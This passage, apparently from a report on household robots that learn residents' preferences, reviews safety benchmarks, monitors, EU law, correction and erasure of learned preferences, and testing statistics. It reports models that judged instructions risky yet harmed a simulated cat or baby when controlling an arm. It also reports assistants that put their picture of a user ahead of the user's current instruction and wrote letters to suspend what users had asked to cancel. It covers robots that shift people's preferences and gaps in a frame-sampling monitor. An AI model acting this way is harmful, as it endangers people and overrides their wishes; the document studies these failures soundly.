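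These results matter for any robot that takes its starting guesses from a language model. Luis may be the best cook in the house, but a robot that passes him over for cooking because of his shoulder will rarely see him cook, so it is unlikely to find out. Designers should therefore keep characteristics such as disability and ethnicity out of the robot's starting guesses about what people like or can do. The robot can still record that Luis cannot reach the top shelf, since it learned that from him. Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon University, reports that the researchers want independent safety certification for such robots, as in aviation and medicine.

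Newer models are much better at recognising danger, but they often act without taking it into account. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 91 hazardous household scenes in a simulator, basing the hazards on British housing standards, international guidance on child safety, and home-insurance surveys. In each scene, carrying out the instruction would create a danger, such as a box of tissues on a lit burner, so the only safe response was to refuse. In twelve further scenes, the instruction was for a similar action that put nothing at risk.

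Twelve general-purpose models controlled a robot arm in these scenes. Each model saw camera images and chose from a menu of movements plus an option to refuse. In a separate test, the researchers gave the models the same scenes and instructions but asked only whether following the instruction would be risky. The table gives results for five of the models.

| Model | Called the instruction risky when asked | Refused because of the danger when in control | Caused harm | Caused harm when only the image showed the danger |
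|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88% | 72% | 24% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93% | 72% | 26% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 57% | 39% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 96% | 13% | 63% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 91% | 8% | 70% | 86% |

GPT-6 Astra, for example, described closing a microwave as risky when a cat was in the way of the door. When it controlled the robot arm, its plan was to keep clear of the cat, but it closed the door and hit the cat.

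The last column is the most relevant to learned preferences. The instructions in those scenes were ordinary requests such as "turn on the stove", and a robot acting on an observed habit would start from an equally innocent plan.

The twelve models did worst on poisoning tasks, which involved putting medicine or a cleaning product near food or within reach of a baby or a kitten. They caused harm in 61% of attempts and refused in only 7%. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because moving a closed bottle looks much less harmful than directly injuring someone. One model took care to stay "clear of the baby" to avoid a collision, but still put medicine next to the baby.

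In 49% of harmful attempts, the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard. Reminding the models that the people and animals in the images were living beings lowered the overall rate of harm from 37% to 30%, so a written reminder helps but is not a fixed limit.

Chang and colleagues also tested vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into arm movements. These models almost never declined a task, and they caused little harm mainly because they could seldom carry out the instructions. A robot can therefore become more dangerous as it gets better at chores. After the researchers trained one of the models, π0.5, on harmless versions of the tasks, it completed more of the safe scenes, but its rate of harm rose from 19% to 35%.

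The tests used a simulated tabletop, where "harm" meant that objects reached a dangerous arrangement. They did not cover locked doors, lifting people or spending money. Still, the gap between the models' answers and their actions suggests that a better design would include a separate check for risk before the robot carries out a plan. Most of the models did well at judging risk. The published scores cover only hazardous scenes, though, so they don't show how often such a check would block harmless chores.

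Another model could also watch the robot while it works. *HomeSafe-Bench*, by Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026), contains 438 simulated or AI-generated videos of household robots about to cause harm. For each video, the researchers marked when the danger became visible and when it was too late to prevent the harm. They set the deadline for intervening at 200 milliseconds before that second point. Existing models often missed important objects, misjudged the timing, or failed to work out what would happen next.

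Their own monitor, HD-Guard, uses two models. A small, fast one labels each camera frame green, yellow or red. Red stops the robot, and yellow triggers a larger model to analyse the scene while the small one continues monitoring. Pu and colleagues report that this gave a better balance between speed and accuracy. But the monitor checks only one frame a second while everything looks safe, so an arm moving at 50 centimetres per second travels that far between checks. It also looks for dangerous actions, so it would not have detected that the robot had stopped bringing Luis's pill.

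### What the law requires of a robot that keeps learning

The European Union has the most detailed rules for robots that change after they are sold, but many do not apply yet. The table shows their status in early December 2026.

| Rule | What it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation | Companies' use of personal data | Since 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, prohibited practices | Emotion recognition at work and in education | Since 2 February 2025 |
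| Product Liability Directive | Compensation for harm from defective products | Products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | Safety of machines, including ones that learn | From 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Emotion recognition in other places | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation | AI that affects a machine's safety | By 2 August 2028 |

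ISO 13482, the 2014 international safety standard for personal care robots, requires designers to make sure that a robot's wrong decisions do not create an unacceptable risk. The revised version, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers personal and commercial robots and adds information on functional safety, which concerns whether safety systems work when needed. ISO registered the final draft in July 2025, and it was still awaiting approval in June 2026. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

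A separate early draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, shows why factory rules are not enough. It defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access, whereas service robots may be used with people of any age or ability. Fencing off the robot, as a factory can, would not work for Teo because he lives with it.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, comes closest to requiring a fixed layer. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its users may change settings or rules in a way that could be dangerous, even while the machine is learning. A control system with "self-evolving behaviour" must keep the machine within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time.

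The Regulation does not explicitly define "self-evolving behaviour", as the testing company Intertek (2025) points out. A robot that updates its estimate of where Ana likes her mugs seems to qualify, but manufacturers and inspectors may disagree. The Regulation also excludes many electrical household appliances that other EU product laws cover, so a manufacturer might argue that its humanoid is an excluded appliance.

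Machines in six categories need an independent assessment, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. One category covers safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. If a robot's safety layer is fixed and only its preference software learns, the manufacturer can probably avoid this requirement. That gives companies a good reason to keep the safety layer fixed. But outsiders might never examine the software that made the robot stop bringing Luis's pill, because the company sells that software as a convenience.

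IBF Solutions reports that industry representatives have asked for more time before the Regulation takes effect, partly because many of the supporting standards would not be ready before 2026. The date is still 20 January 2027, according to a document from the Northern Ireland Assembly. The Regulation, which will also apply in Northern Ireland, will then replace the older Machinery Directive.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved the main AI requirements for machines out of the AI Act. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the change should spare manufacturers a second assessment, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. A learning robot sold in 2027 will have to meet the Machinery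 Regulation's general safety requirements, possibly before the detailed ones on AI exist.

**Emotion recognition.** The AI Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Ana's home is a workplace for her cleaner, so a robot that assessed the cleaner's mood might break the ban. Elsewhere, the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk, so from 2 December 2027 providers must meet requirements on matters such as risk management and human oversight.

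The Act's definition covers software that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, but excludes physical states such as pain. Noticing that Luis's shoulder hurts would therefore not be covered, but inferring from his face that he is reluctant to take the mug probably would be. It is less clear whether the definition covers a robot that only times his answers.

Some robots will stay exempt from the high-risk rules for longer. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline, the European Union also exempts later units until the model's design changes significantly. It is unclear whether anything a robot learns in Ana's kitchen could count as such a change.

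**Liability.** The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes the manufacturer liable if a defect in the robot hurts someone, even if nobody was careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) set that date, replacing the 9 December date given in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules.

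The Commission's 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, would have required courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it is defective. The final Directive keeps this factor. A manufacturer will therefore find it hard to argue that its robot was safe when it left the factory and only later learned to withhold a pill.

Luis would still have to prove his case, but the reform makes this easier, according to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*. The reform also extends the liability period to 25 years in exceptional cases where symptoms emerge slowly. It covers injuries and damaged belongings, but not purely financial losses such as the money Ana spent on unwanted coffee.

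**Data protection.** The General Data Protection Regulation mostly exempts what Ana does with data for purely household purposes, but it applies to a company that collects recordings or profiles from her robot. A record of the pills Luis takes is health data, which the company may use only with his explicit consent or on another narrow legal ground. Ana's agreement to the terms of sale would not normally count as his consent.

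American law deals with home robots mainly through general rules. Companies must report dangerous product defects to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Pu and colleagues used the commission's hospital injury data to identify household hazards. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects a scan of someone's facial geometry. The United States has also adopted part of ISO 10218 as a national standard, but ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, not home robots. Its latest revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

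Two Chinese industry bodies published an initiative on humanoids for emotional companionship in July 2026, according to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026). It followed the launch of UBTech's U1 humanoids, which the company says can recognise more than 20 emotions with over 90% accuracy. UBTech had taken more than 13,000 advance orders. The initiative urges companies to practise "technology for good", but it is not a law. China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, does bind such companies. It requires separate consent for sensitive data, including biometric and health data, and a parent's consent for data about children under 14.

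## Letting people see, correct and erase what the robot has learned

A legal right to correct or delete data does little for Luis if he doesn't know that the robot has learned to treat his pill as optional. Households have used the Nest thermostat, a simpler device that learns from what they do, for fifteen years. Its owners struggled to understand and correct what it had learned, although it controlled only the temperature.

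### Living with a thermostat that learns

The Nest went on sale in October 2011 as the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. It recorded when people changed the temperature, built a schedule from these changes in about a week, and then kept adjusting it. Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people in 19 households for *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, and ten of them also kept a diary for about three weeks. Most were technically skilled, so inexperience does not explain the trouble they had.

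One man turned the temperature down while his pregnant daughter was visiting, because she disliked the heat. His Nest thermostat added the change to its daily schedule, since it had no way to detect that the change was needed only during her visit. Six months after saying that the thermostat worked well, he felt that he had lost control of it and was thinking of uninstalling it.

Other owners misunderstood how the Nest learned. One deleted some temporary changes from the schedule, found that the Nest had stopped learning, and assumed this was his fault. Another turned off the feature that saves energy when the motion sensor detects nobody, because it had let his house heat up while he was working there. He still walked past the sensor every hour for the next six hours, just in case. Nine people said the Nest remembered their settings well enough, and eight said the learning worked badly.

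Yang, Newman and Forlizzi (2014), in *Making Sustainability Sustainable*, interviewed 15 people from nine of these households 12 to 21 months after they installed the thermostat. Most now used it only to change the temperature directly, and many had not looked at the schedule for six months or more. In four of the nine households, people discovered during the interview that the Nest was not doing what they thought it was. One couple's thermostat had cooled the house over a weekend while they were away. A woman in another household said hers knew what temperature the family liked at various times of day, but one of their two thermostats had no schedule.

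They had stopped checking because the novelty wore off, they trusted the device, they forgot, or they didn't care enough about saving energy. One man who hadn't checked for about a year said he had faith in it, partly because "it lights up when you put your hand near it".

A household robot could easily mistake a visitor's wishes for a routine in the same way, and its owners would probably lose interest in checking even sooner, because they would have hundreds of preferences to review. But a robot can see that there is a visitor and ask why Ana changed something, and many of its mistakes are easy to see, like a mug in the wrong place. Its omissions are harder to notice. If the robot stops bringing a pill, people could miss that as easily as an air conditioner running in an empty house, and the missed pill is far more dangerous. The thermostat studies covered few people, mostly enthusiasts,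 so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

### Correcting an inferred preference

The table shows how the robot could have let Luis correct its mistake about his mug.

| Step | In this household | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Show the preference in words | "I think you prefer the blue mug." | Luis learns that the robot has drawn a conclusion. |
| Show the observations behind it | "You took it on nine mornings out of ten. The white mug was on the top shelf." | He can see that the robot has overlooked his shoulder. |
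| Accept a change | "I like the white one better, but I can't reach it." | He corrects the reason as well as the conclusion. |
| Apply it to related cases | The robot rechecks what it inferred from his choice of plates and tea. | He doesn't have to correct each mistake separately. |
| Confirm | "I'll keep the white mug on the low hook. Are your favourite plates too high as well?" | He can catch a misunderstanding before the robot acts on it. |

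Few people will open an app to read all this. Yang and Newman suggest explaining a little at a time, while people go about their usual activities. When the robot sets down the blue mug, it could tell Luis why it chose that one.

The robot should also store the evidence for each rule. Hyk and Saisubramanian told their language model to write clear directives, such as "Always serve drinks cold, never hot". If Luis read that rule a year later, he couldn't tell whether it was a firm wish or something he had said during a heatwave.

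A physical correction is harder to interpret than a spoken one. If Ana pushes the robot's arm aside as it carries soup past her laptop, she changes the arm's height, its path and its distance from everything on the table, and she could have meant to correct any of these. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, let people move the objects instead, while the robot's motion stays the same. If Ana moves the laptop away from the robot's path, the correction can only be about the laptop.

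*Pack It My Way* (Kotapati, Gao and Lin, 2026) tested whether a robot could still apply a person's correction after the objects around it had moved. Twelve people corrected where a robot arm packed an object, either through a remote operator or by speaking to a voice agent. The robot stored each correction as a distance and direction from other objects, then applied it after the researchers had rearranged those objects. The voice agent did about as well as the operator in two of the three kinds of task, although more participants considered the operator reliable. Storing "three centimetres from the glass" is better than storing a point on the table, but it leaves out the reason for the correction. If the person wanted the gap because the glass is fragile, the robot should keep the same distance from a china cup, but it may not do so without a record of that reason.

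Patel and Chernova's system uses the reason a person gives for a correction to apply it to other tasks. If someone tells the system not to cook pasta because they are particular about food, it should infer that they don't want it to cook an omelette either, though it may still prepare the ingredients. A robot should confirm such a guess the first time it would affect what the robot does.

### Correcting one act or the rule

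When the robot puts a mug on the shelf and Ana then moves it to the cupboard, she may want that mug there today, that mug there always, or all the mugs there. Yang and Newman propose that a device should learn from people's ordinary behaviour but let them mark exceptions. They acknowledge that people may not know at the time whether something is an exception.

Spoken corrections often indicate whether they are meant to last. In *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model stores only what should still be true in later conversations. It adds "Always cook 2 eggs from now on" to the user's file, but not "I don't want meat today". When a user called Bob mentions that he takes his charger everywhere and has to leave by five, the system stores only the fact about the charger.

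If it is unclear whether a correction applies once or permanently, the robot should correct what it is doing immediately and ask, "Just today, or from now on?" before it changes the rule. But if the correction is a restriction that protects someone, such as Ana saying "no peanuts for Teo", the robot should assume it is permanent until she says otherwise.

The robot also needs to know whether its old rule was wrong from the start or has become outdated. If Luis says he never liked the blue mug, the robot misread him and should recheck whatever else it inferred in the same way. If he used to like the mug but no longer does, the old observations were sound and the robot has no new reason to doubt its other conclusions.

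### How well current systems revise their notes

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called PAHF that keeps short written notes about each user. It looks up the relevant notes before it acts, and asks a question if the notes don't make clear what to do. If the user corrects it afterwards, it rewrites the closest note or adds a new one.

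The researchers tested PAHF on simulated home and office tasks, with 40 simulated users whose preferences were deliberately unusual. After learning, the system had to choose the right object or place in 1,200 new situations without any feedback. The researchers then changed the users' preferences, let the system learn again and repeated the test.

| What the system could use | Correct before preferences changed | Correct after they changed |
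|---|---|---|
| No notes | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Notes, with questions before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Notes, with corrections after acting | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Notes, with both (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% |

After the change, the version that only asked questions did worse than the version with no notes. Its notes were out of date but looked complete, so it rarely asked. Ana's robot would have the same problem if it had stored "coffee at breakfast" and she had since given up coffee.

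Liang and colleagues also prove that if the system updates its notes after the first error following each change, and nothing else is ambiguous, it makes at most one mistake per change. Without corrections, the number of mistakes keeps growing as it does more tasks. But the proof assumes that somebody corrects that first mistake. The simulated users did, and even with all this feedback, PAHF was wrong about three times in ten. Many of the Nest's owners had stopped checking, so a robot cannot take silence after an error as approval.

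Wang and colleagues tested CarryOn with a real robot arm that made sandwiches from toast, lettuce and ham. They told CarryOn about a user's diet, restarted the program, and then asked only for a sandwich. All 24 steps it chose were correct. After they revised the diet in another conversation, 20 out of 24 were correct. These figures cover CarryOn's choice of steps, not whether the arm carried them out. With so few steps, some of the drop could be chance.

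In the examples Wang and colleagues show, a sandwich took three or four steps, so 24 steps would make about six to eight sandwiches. If each of the four errors fell in a different sandwich, about half would be wrong. Wang and colleagues do not list the individual errors. Leaving out a slice of toast would be a nuisance, but serving ham to Ana after she has become a vegetarian would be a serious failure. This is another reason to keep allergens among the fixed limits.

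If a robot keeps an old entry beside the new one, it could make mistakes. In simulated tests with objects that had moved, CarryOn both recorded the new location and removed the old one in 153 of 176 cases. A robot can make these mistakes easier to catch by naming the ingredients before it starts making food, as CarryOn does in one example when it announces a vegetarian sandwich with toast and lettuce.

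### When preferences change

A robot that learns from choices can follow a change without anyone announcing it if it gives recent observations more weight. Suppose Ana has drunk coffee every morning for a year and then switches to tea. If each observation keeps a fraction λ (lambda) of its weight from one day to the next, tea's share of the total weight after n mornings is about:

share for tea = 1 − λⁿ

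The table shows when that share passes 50% and the robot starts making tea. It also shows how far the robot would be misled if Ana drank tea for only two mornings because of a stomach bug. (The numbers are illustrative.)

| Weight an observation keeps each day | Mornings until the robot switches to tea | Share for tea after a two-day stomach bug |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 366 | 1% |
| 98% | 35 | 4% |
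| 90% | 7 | 19% |
| 70% | 2 | 51% |

At 98%, Ana would have to refuse coffee for five weeks before the robot adapted. At 70%, the robot adapts in two days but also brings her tea on the morning she has recovered. No setting solves this completely, because after two mornings the robot can't tell a stomach bug from a lasting change. But if Ana normally skips coffee one morning in twenty, she would skip two in a row by chance only about once in 400 times, which is rare enough to justify asking whether she has given it up.

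When Luis has flu and wants soup and silence, the robot should set aside his usual preferences until he is better. A new baby changes many things at once, so the robot should instead become less sure of everything it has learned about noise, sleep and mealtimes. Otherwise the parents would have to correct the vacuuming, the radio and the washing machine one by one.

A diet is harder because the person may want two incompatible things. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. A robot given both requests hasn't misread either. As with Luis's pill, it should usually mention the earlier request once and then do what Alice asks now. If she has specifically told it to hold her to her diet, it can decline to fetch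 biscuits.

The robot should never pretend to comply with an instruction. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Wei Yang (2026) studied text assistants that put their picture of a user ahead of the user's current instruction. In an experiment with 360 people, fewer completed the task when the assistant resisted openly, but the letters they sent still did what they had asked for. When the assistant instead wrote a letter to suspend something the user had asked to cancel, 75% sent it, including 11 people who still said they wanted to cancel. Similarly, if a robot quietly left the ham out of Ana's sandwich, she might eat the sandwich anyway, and the robot would record another vegetarian lunch.

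### When the robot causes the change

Suppose the robot sees Ana put one mug on the open shelf. With β at 1, it becomes 73% sure that she prefers the shelf, and moves all the other mugs there. Ana now puts clean mugs on the shelf only because the rest are there. If the robot counts ten of these as free choices, its odds that she prefers the shelf rise to about 60,000 to 1. The odds should have stayed at 2.72 to 1, as with the full cupboard.

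Nest owners adapted to their thermostat too. One erased his whole schedule and then limited himself to three adjustments a day so that the Nest would not learn a chaotic schedule. *A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall*, a report on a trial in Washington State from 2013 to 2015, found from metered data that some people raised their temperature settings after they got a Nest and others lowered them. A robot should therefore record which arrangements it made, and give little weight to choices that merely go along with them.

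But Ana may really come to like the shelf. *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics* (2022) argues that a robot that adapts to people changes their behaviour, which can change their preferences. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar point about online content. Someone's repeated choice of the same thing may reflect what they already liked, what they saw earlier, or both.

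A robot's physical presence could strengthen the effect. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people in healthcare settings follow instructions from a robot more readily than from a tablet, although studies of trust in other settings have mixed results.

Carroll and colleagues show how a robot could influence people without anyone intending it. Suppose Luis likes to fetch his own newspaper. If the robot brings it, he dislikes this by 10 units on the first day, then gets used to it and values it at 2 units a day. A robot that adds up his daily satisfaction gets a positive total from the seventh day, so it will keep bringing the newspaper. By his original preferences, every one of those days was a loss, and he may also have become weaker from walking less.

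They compare eight answers to the question of which preferences should count, and find problems with all of them.

| Whose judgement counts | Problem |
|---|---|
| Luis on each day | The robot gains by changing him into someone easier to please. |
| Luis at the end | His earlier objections count for nothing. |
| Luis at the start | The robot holds him to old wishes even if he has good reason to change his mind. |
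| Luis as he would have become without the robot | The robot gets no credit for helping him change for the better. |
| Luis on each day, if the robot leaves the course of his preferences unchanged | The robot may be able to do very little. |
| Luis today, ignoring later effects | The robot plans badly and can still influence him quickly. |
| One version of Luis that the designers choose | Somebody has to decide which version is right. |
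| Every version of Luis, all of whom must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction passes. |

Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without solving this problem. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that influence is unavoidable, so designers should control how AI systems shape people's preferences and limit the changes to ones people endorse on reflection. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) found that, in a model, holding on to past preferences made people worse off and faster updating could partly offset this. But faster updating doesn't show whether the robot caused the change it is following.

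The last row of the table is too strict to apply to every chore, but it is a useful test of when the robot should ask. Moving the mugs would probably pass, since Ana can easily move them back. Taking over the newspaper errand would fail, so the robot should ask Luis first and mention that he would be walking less. It should also introduce such changes one at a time, so that the family can notice and reverse each one.

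### Erasing what the robot has learned

CarryOn keeps its notes about each user in a text file with one fact per line. Ana can have the line about her diet deleted, and the robot's next plan will not contain it. With the numerical method, if she wants the robot to forget one mug on the shelf, it can divide the odds by the factor of 2.72 that the mug contributed. To do this, it must have kept a record of each observation.

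Deleting the line is not quite enough, because the same fact may survive in video, backups or a rule that the robot derived from it. CarryOn also reviews recent conversations for facts to store, so a similar robot could write the deleted line back unless it erased the conversation too. If Luis deletes a note about his shoulder problem, the robot may infer the problem again within a week. To prevent this, it would have to keep an instruction not to learn about his shoulder, which itself reveals something about him. An instruction covering a broad category, such as health, would reveal the least.

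Erasure is much harder when a company has used the family's data to train a model. Training gradually adjusts a huge number of numerical weights, and each weight reflects examples from many homes. No single weight contains Ana's diet, so nobody can simply delete it. The company could retrain the model without her data, but *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (2026) notes that this is often impractical, even though Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to erasure.

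Researchers are developing less computationally intensive methods, known as machine unlearning, that adjust a trained model to remove the influence of particular data. According to *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), lighter methods often leave traces of the data, stronger ones need much more computation, and current tests cannot guarantee that the data is unrecoverable. *Unlearning Imperative* (2025) reports that language models can still reproduce names, addresses and medical notes that appear to have been removed.

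Designers can avoid most of this difficulty by training the shared model on general skills and keeping each family's preferences in separate files. When Ana asks for a sandwich, the robot can read about her diet in a file, so that information doesn't need to be in the model's weights. This protects her only if the maker also keeps the robot's recordings and conversations out of the training data.

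## Testing the robot before and after it enters a home

A family can correct only the mistakes it notices, and Luis might not notice that the robot had stopped bringing his pill. The builder therefore has to look for dangerous mistakes before the robot enters the home, and keep looking afterwards.

### Five stages of testing

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Whether the robot predicts choices that people really made | How people respond to what the robot does |
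| Simulated residents | Whether the robot finds a preference that the researchers set, and what it does in situations too dangerous to stage with people | Whether real people choose as the simulated ones do |
| Volunteers in a laboratory | Whether the robot copes with real speech, movement and inconsistency | Old habits, family disagreements, and anything that takes weeks to develop |
| Supervised homes | Whether it copes with a family's own rooms, belongings and routines | What happens when no engineer is there to stop or restart it |
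| Unsupervised homes | Rare errors, and whether people keep checking | Why an error happened, unless the robot keeps good records |

Simulated residents can make a robot look much better than it is. Suppose a builder programs a simulated Ana to choose by the exponential formula with β at 1, and the robot interprets her choices with the same formula. She makes only the mistakes that the formula predicts. The robot always knows when her cupboard is full, and she never puts glasses on a high shelf out of habit. Given enough mugs, the robot is almost certain to find her preference, so the test checks its arithmetic but not its assumptions about people. The pizza-making robot had this advantage in simulation and did much worse with real people.

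A better test simulates residents whose choices follow a model the robot doesn't have. Some could follow old habits, some could lapse at night, and some could lack certain options. If the robot's error rises sharply with one of these groups, the builder has found a weakness before it affects anyone.

Using a language model to play the residents avoids the shared formula, but the simulated residents may be too typical. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared simulated answers with real people's answers to 22 survey questions. The model predicted fairly well which questions would get higher average answers, with a correlation of 0.71. It was much worse at predicting which questions people would disagree about, with a correlation of 0.31. Between two halves of the human sample, the correlations were 0.98 for average answers and 0.92 for disagreement. Surveys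 are very different from chores, but a robot tested on simulated families with too little disagreement might never be tested with anyone like Luis.

Researchers deliberately leave things out of laboratory tests. In the University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025), Amal Nanavati, who led the robot's development, explains that researchers can study one part of a system only by controlling everything else about the meal.

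In a supervised home, the robot can begin by recording what it would do without doing it. If it records at breakfast that it would take the walking stick to the hall, a reviewer can see that Luis is sitting on the chair where the stick hangs, and the builder can learn of the mistake before anyone falls. This trial can't show how the family would react to the robot's actions.

### What to measure besides success

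A success rate counts a misplaced mug and a missing walking stick as one error each, so the builder needs other measures as well.

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Wrong proactive actions | Separately for each level of severity |
| Calibration | The share of actions that were right among those the robot rated, say, 95% certain |
| Questions | How many each person gets a day, and how many they ignore |
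| Time until someone notices an error | From the action to the first objection or correction |
| Results for each person | The lowest individual score, as well as averages by age and disability |

If the robot was 95% sure of each of 100 separate actions, about five should be wrong. If 12 are wrong, the builder should suspect overconfidence, because a well-calibrated robot would get 12 or more wrong in fewer than one in 200 such tests.

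It is hard to measure how long people take to notice a robot's errors because they never notice some of them. Some Nest owners learned of their thermostat's mistakes only when researchers interviewed them. Unnoticed errors will count as successes unless a tester checks for them, for example by visiting every week and going through a random sample of the robot's actions with each resident in private.

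A robot's average success rate can be high even if it always misreads one person. Suppose it acts on inferred preferences 50 times a day, 47 times for Ana and Teo and 3 times for Luis. (The numbers about households in this section are illustrative.) If it is always right about Ana and Teo and always wrong about Luis, its success rate is 94%. If Luis then starts avoiding the robot, so that it acts for him only once a day, the rate rises to 98%.

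A separate average for older people may not reveal the problem either. If the robot is right 95% of the time for nine people over 70 and never right for the tenth, the group's average is still 85.5%. The builder should therefore report the worst individual result. The builder should also recruit people with tremors, slow speech, poor hearing or limited reach, because without them the worst result in the test will be better than the worst in real homes.

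### Right once or right every time

A robot that passes a test once may fail it the next day. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this problem in 18 AI models, using 544 questions that are easy for most people. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The researchers asked each question six times and used the answers to estimate how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total.

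The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure that required every answer to be right. Small differences between models also grew on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure.

If errors were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right in only about 61% of cases. The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Averaged across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. People testing a household robot should therefore repeat each task to find occasional errors, and vary the objects, lighting and layout to find situations in which the robot always fails.

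Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Partly hidden objects contributed to 16% of the cases in which a model failed a question. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score on the stricter measure rose by only 3.1 points for visual questions, compared with 42.4 points for mathematical and symbolic ones.

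Testers should record whether each error began with what the robot saw or with what it inferred, because the two need different fixes. A better choice model would not help a robot that fails to see Luis's stick because a coat half covers it, or that mistakes Ana's hand for his.

These percentages don't measure how often a robot would make mistakes in a kitchen. The models looked at still images, whereas a robot can move its camera and look again, and the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, answering about 91% of the original questions correctly.

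### How many clean trials are enough

A robot that takes 50 actions a day based on inferred preferences takes 18,250 a year. If its builder wants to show that it will make less than one harmful error a year in each home, the error rate must be below 1 in 18,250 actions.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

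(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The robot needs about 54,750 trials without a harmful error for 3 ÷ n to be below 1 in 18,250. One robot would take three years to complete these trials, and 100 robots would take 11 days. If a single harmful error occurs, the requirement rises to about 86,600 trials.

The calculation also assumes that people notice every harmful error. If they notice only half, the robot needs 109,500 trials with no reported errors. The trials must also resemble future use. Testers would learn little about other kitchens from three years in Ana's, or about Luis from 100 homes of healthy young engineers. Finally, the calculation assumes that the robot stays the same, but the robot keeps learning and its maker keeps updating its software. After an important update, the count of trials for the affected behaviours should start again.

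Even one harmful error per home per year is a lot for a product with many owners, because 10,000 homes would have about 27 harmful errors a day.

### Severity classes and staged release

The builder can make the task manageable by setting a different target for each level of harm. This table divides the 50 daily actions into three classes.

| Class | Actions a day | Example of an error | Highest acceptable rate per home | Clean trials needed | Time with 100 homes |
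|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | 40 | A mug goes on the wrong shelf | One a week | 840 | Less than a day |
| Costly | 9 | A cardigan shrinks in the wash | One a year | 9,855 | 11 days |
| Dangerous | 1 | A walking stick disappears | One in 100 years | 109,500 | 3 years |

Nuisance errors are common enough for the builder to count directly, without waiting for an error-free run. Testing costly actions takes a few weeks. Testing dangerous actions would take three years, which is impractical, so the robot should require explicit permission for them or obey a fixed limit, rather than act on an inferred preference.

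The builder then has to test whether the limit holds, which is much quicker because testers can create the situation deliberately. They can hang a stick on a chair thousands of times in simulation and hundreds of times in a laboratory, varying the stick, the chair and the lighting. These tests cover only dangers that somebody has thought of.

Releasing the robot in stages limits how many people an unforeseen error can affect. Ten robots taking 50 actions a day would complete 15,000 actions in 30 days. If none of those actions caused harm, the upper bound would still be 3.7 harmful errors a year for each home. Another 30 days in 100 homes would bring the total to 165,000 actions and lower the bound to 0.33 if there were still no harmful errors. The first ten families take the greatest risk, so their robots should do only things that are easy to reverse, and an engineer should be on call. Each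 new kind of action should go through the same stages, because placing mugs correctly is no evidence that the robot can do the laundry.

### What long stays in real homes have found

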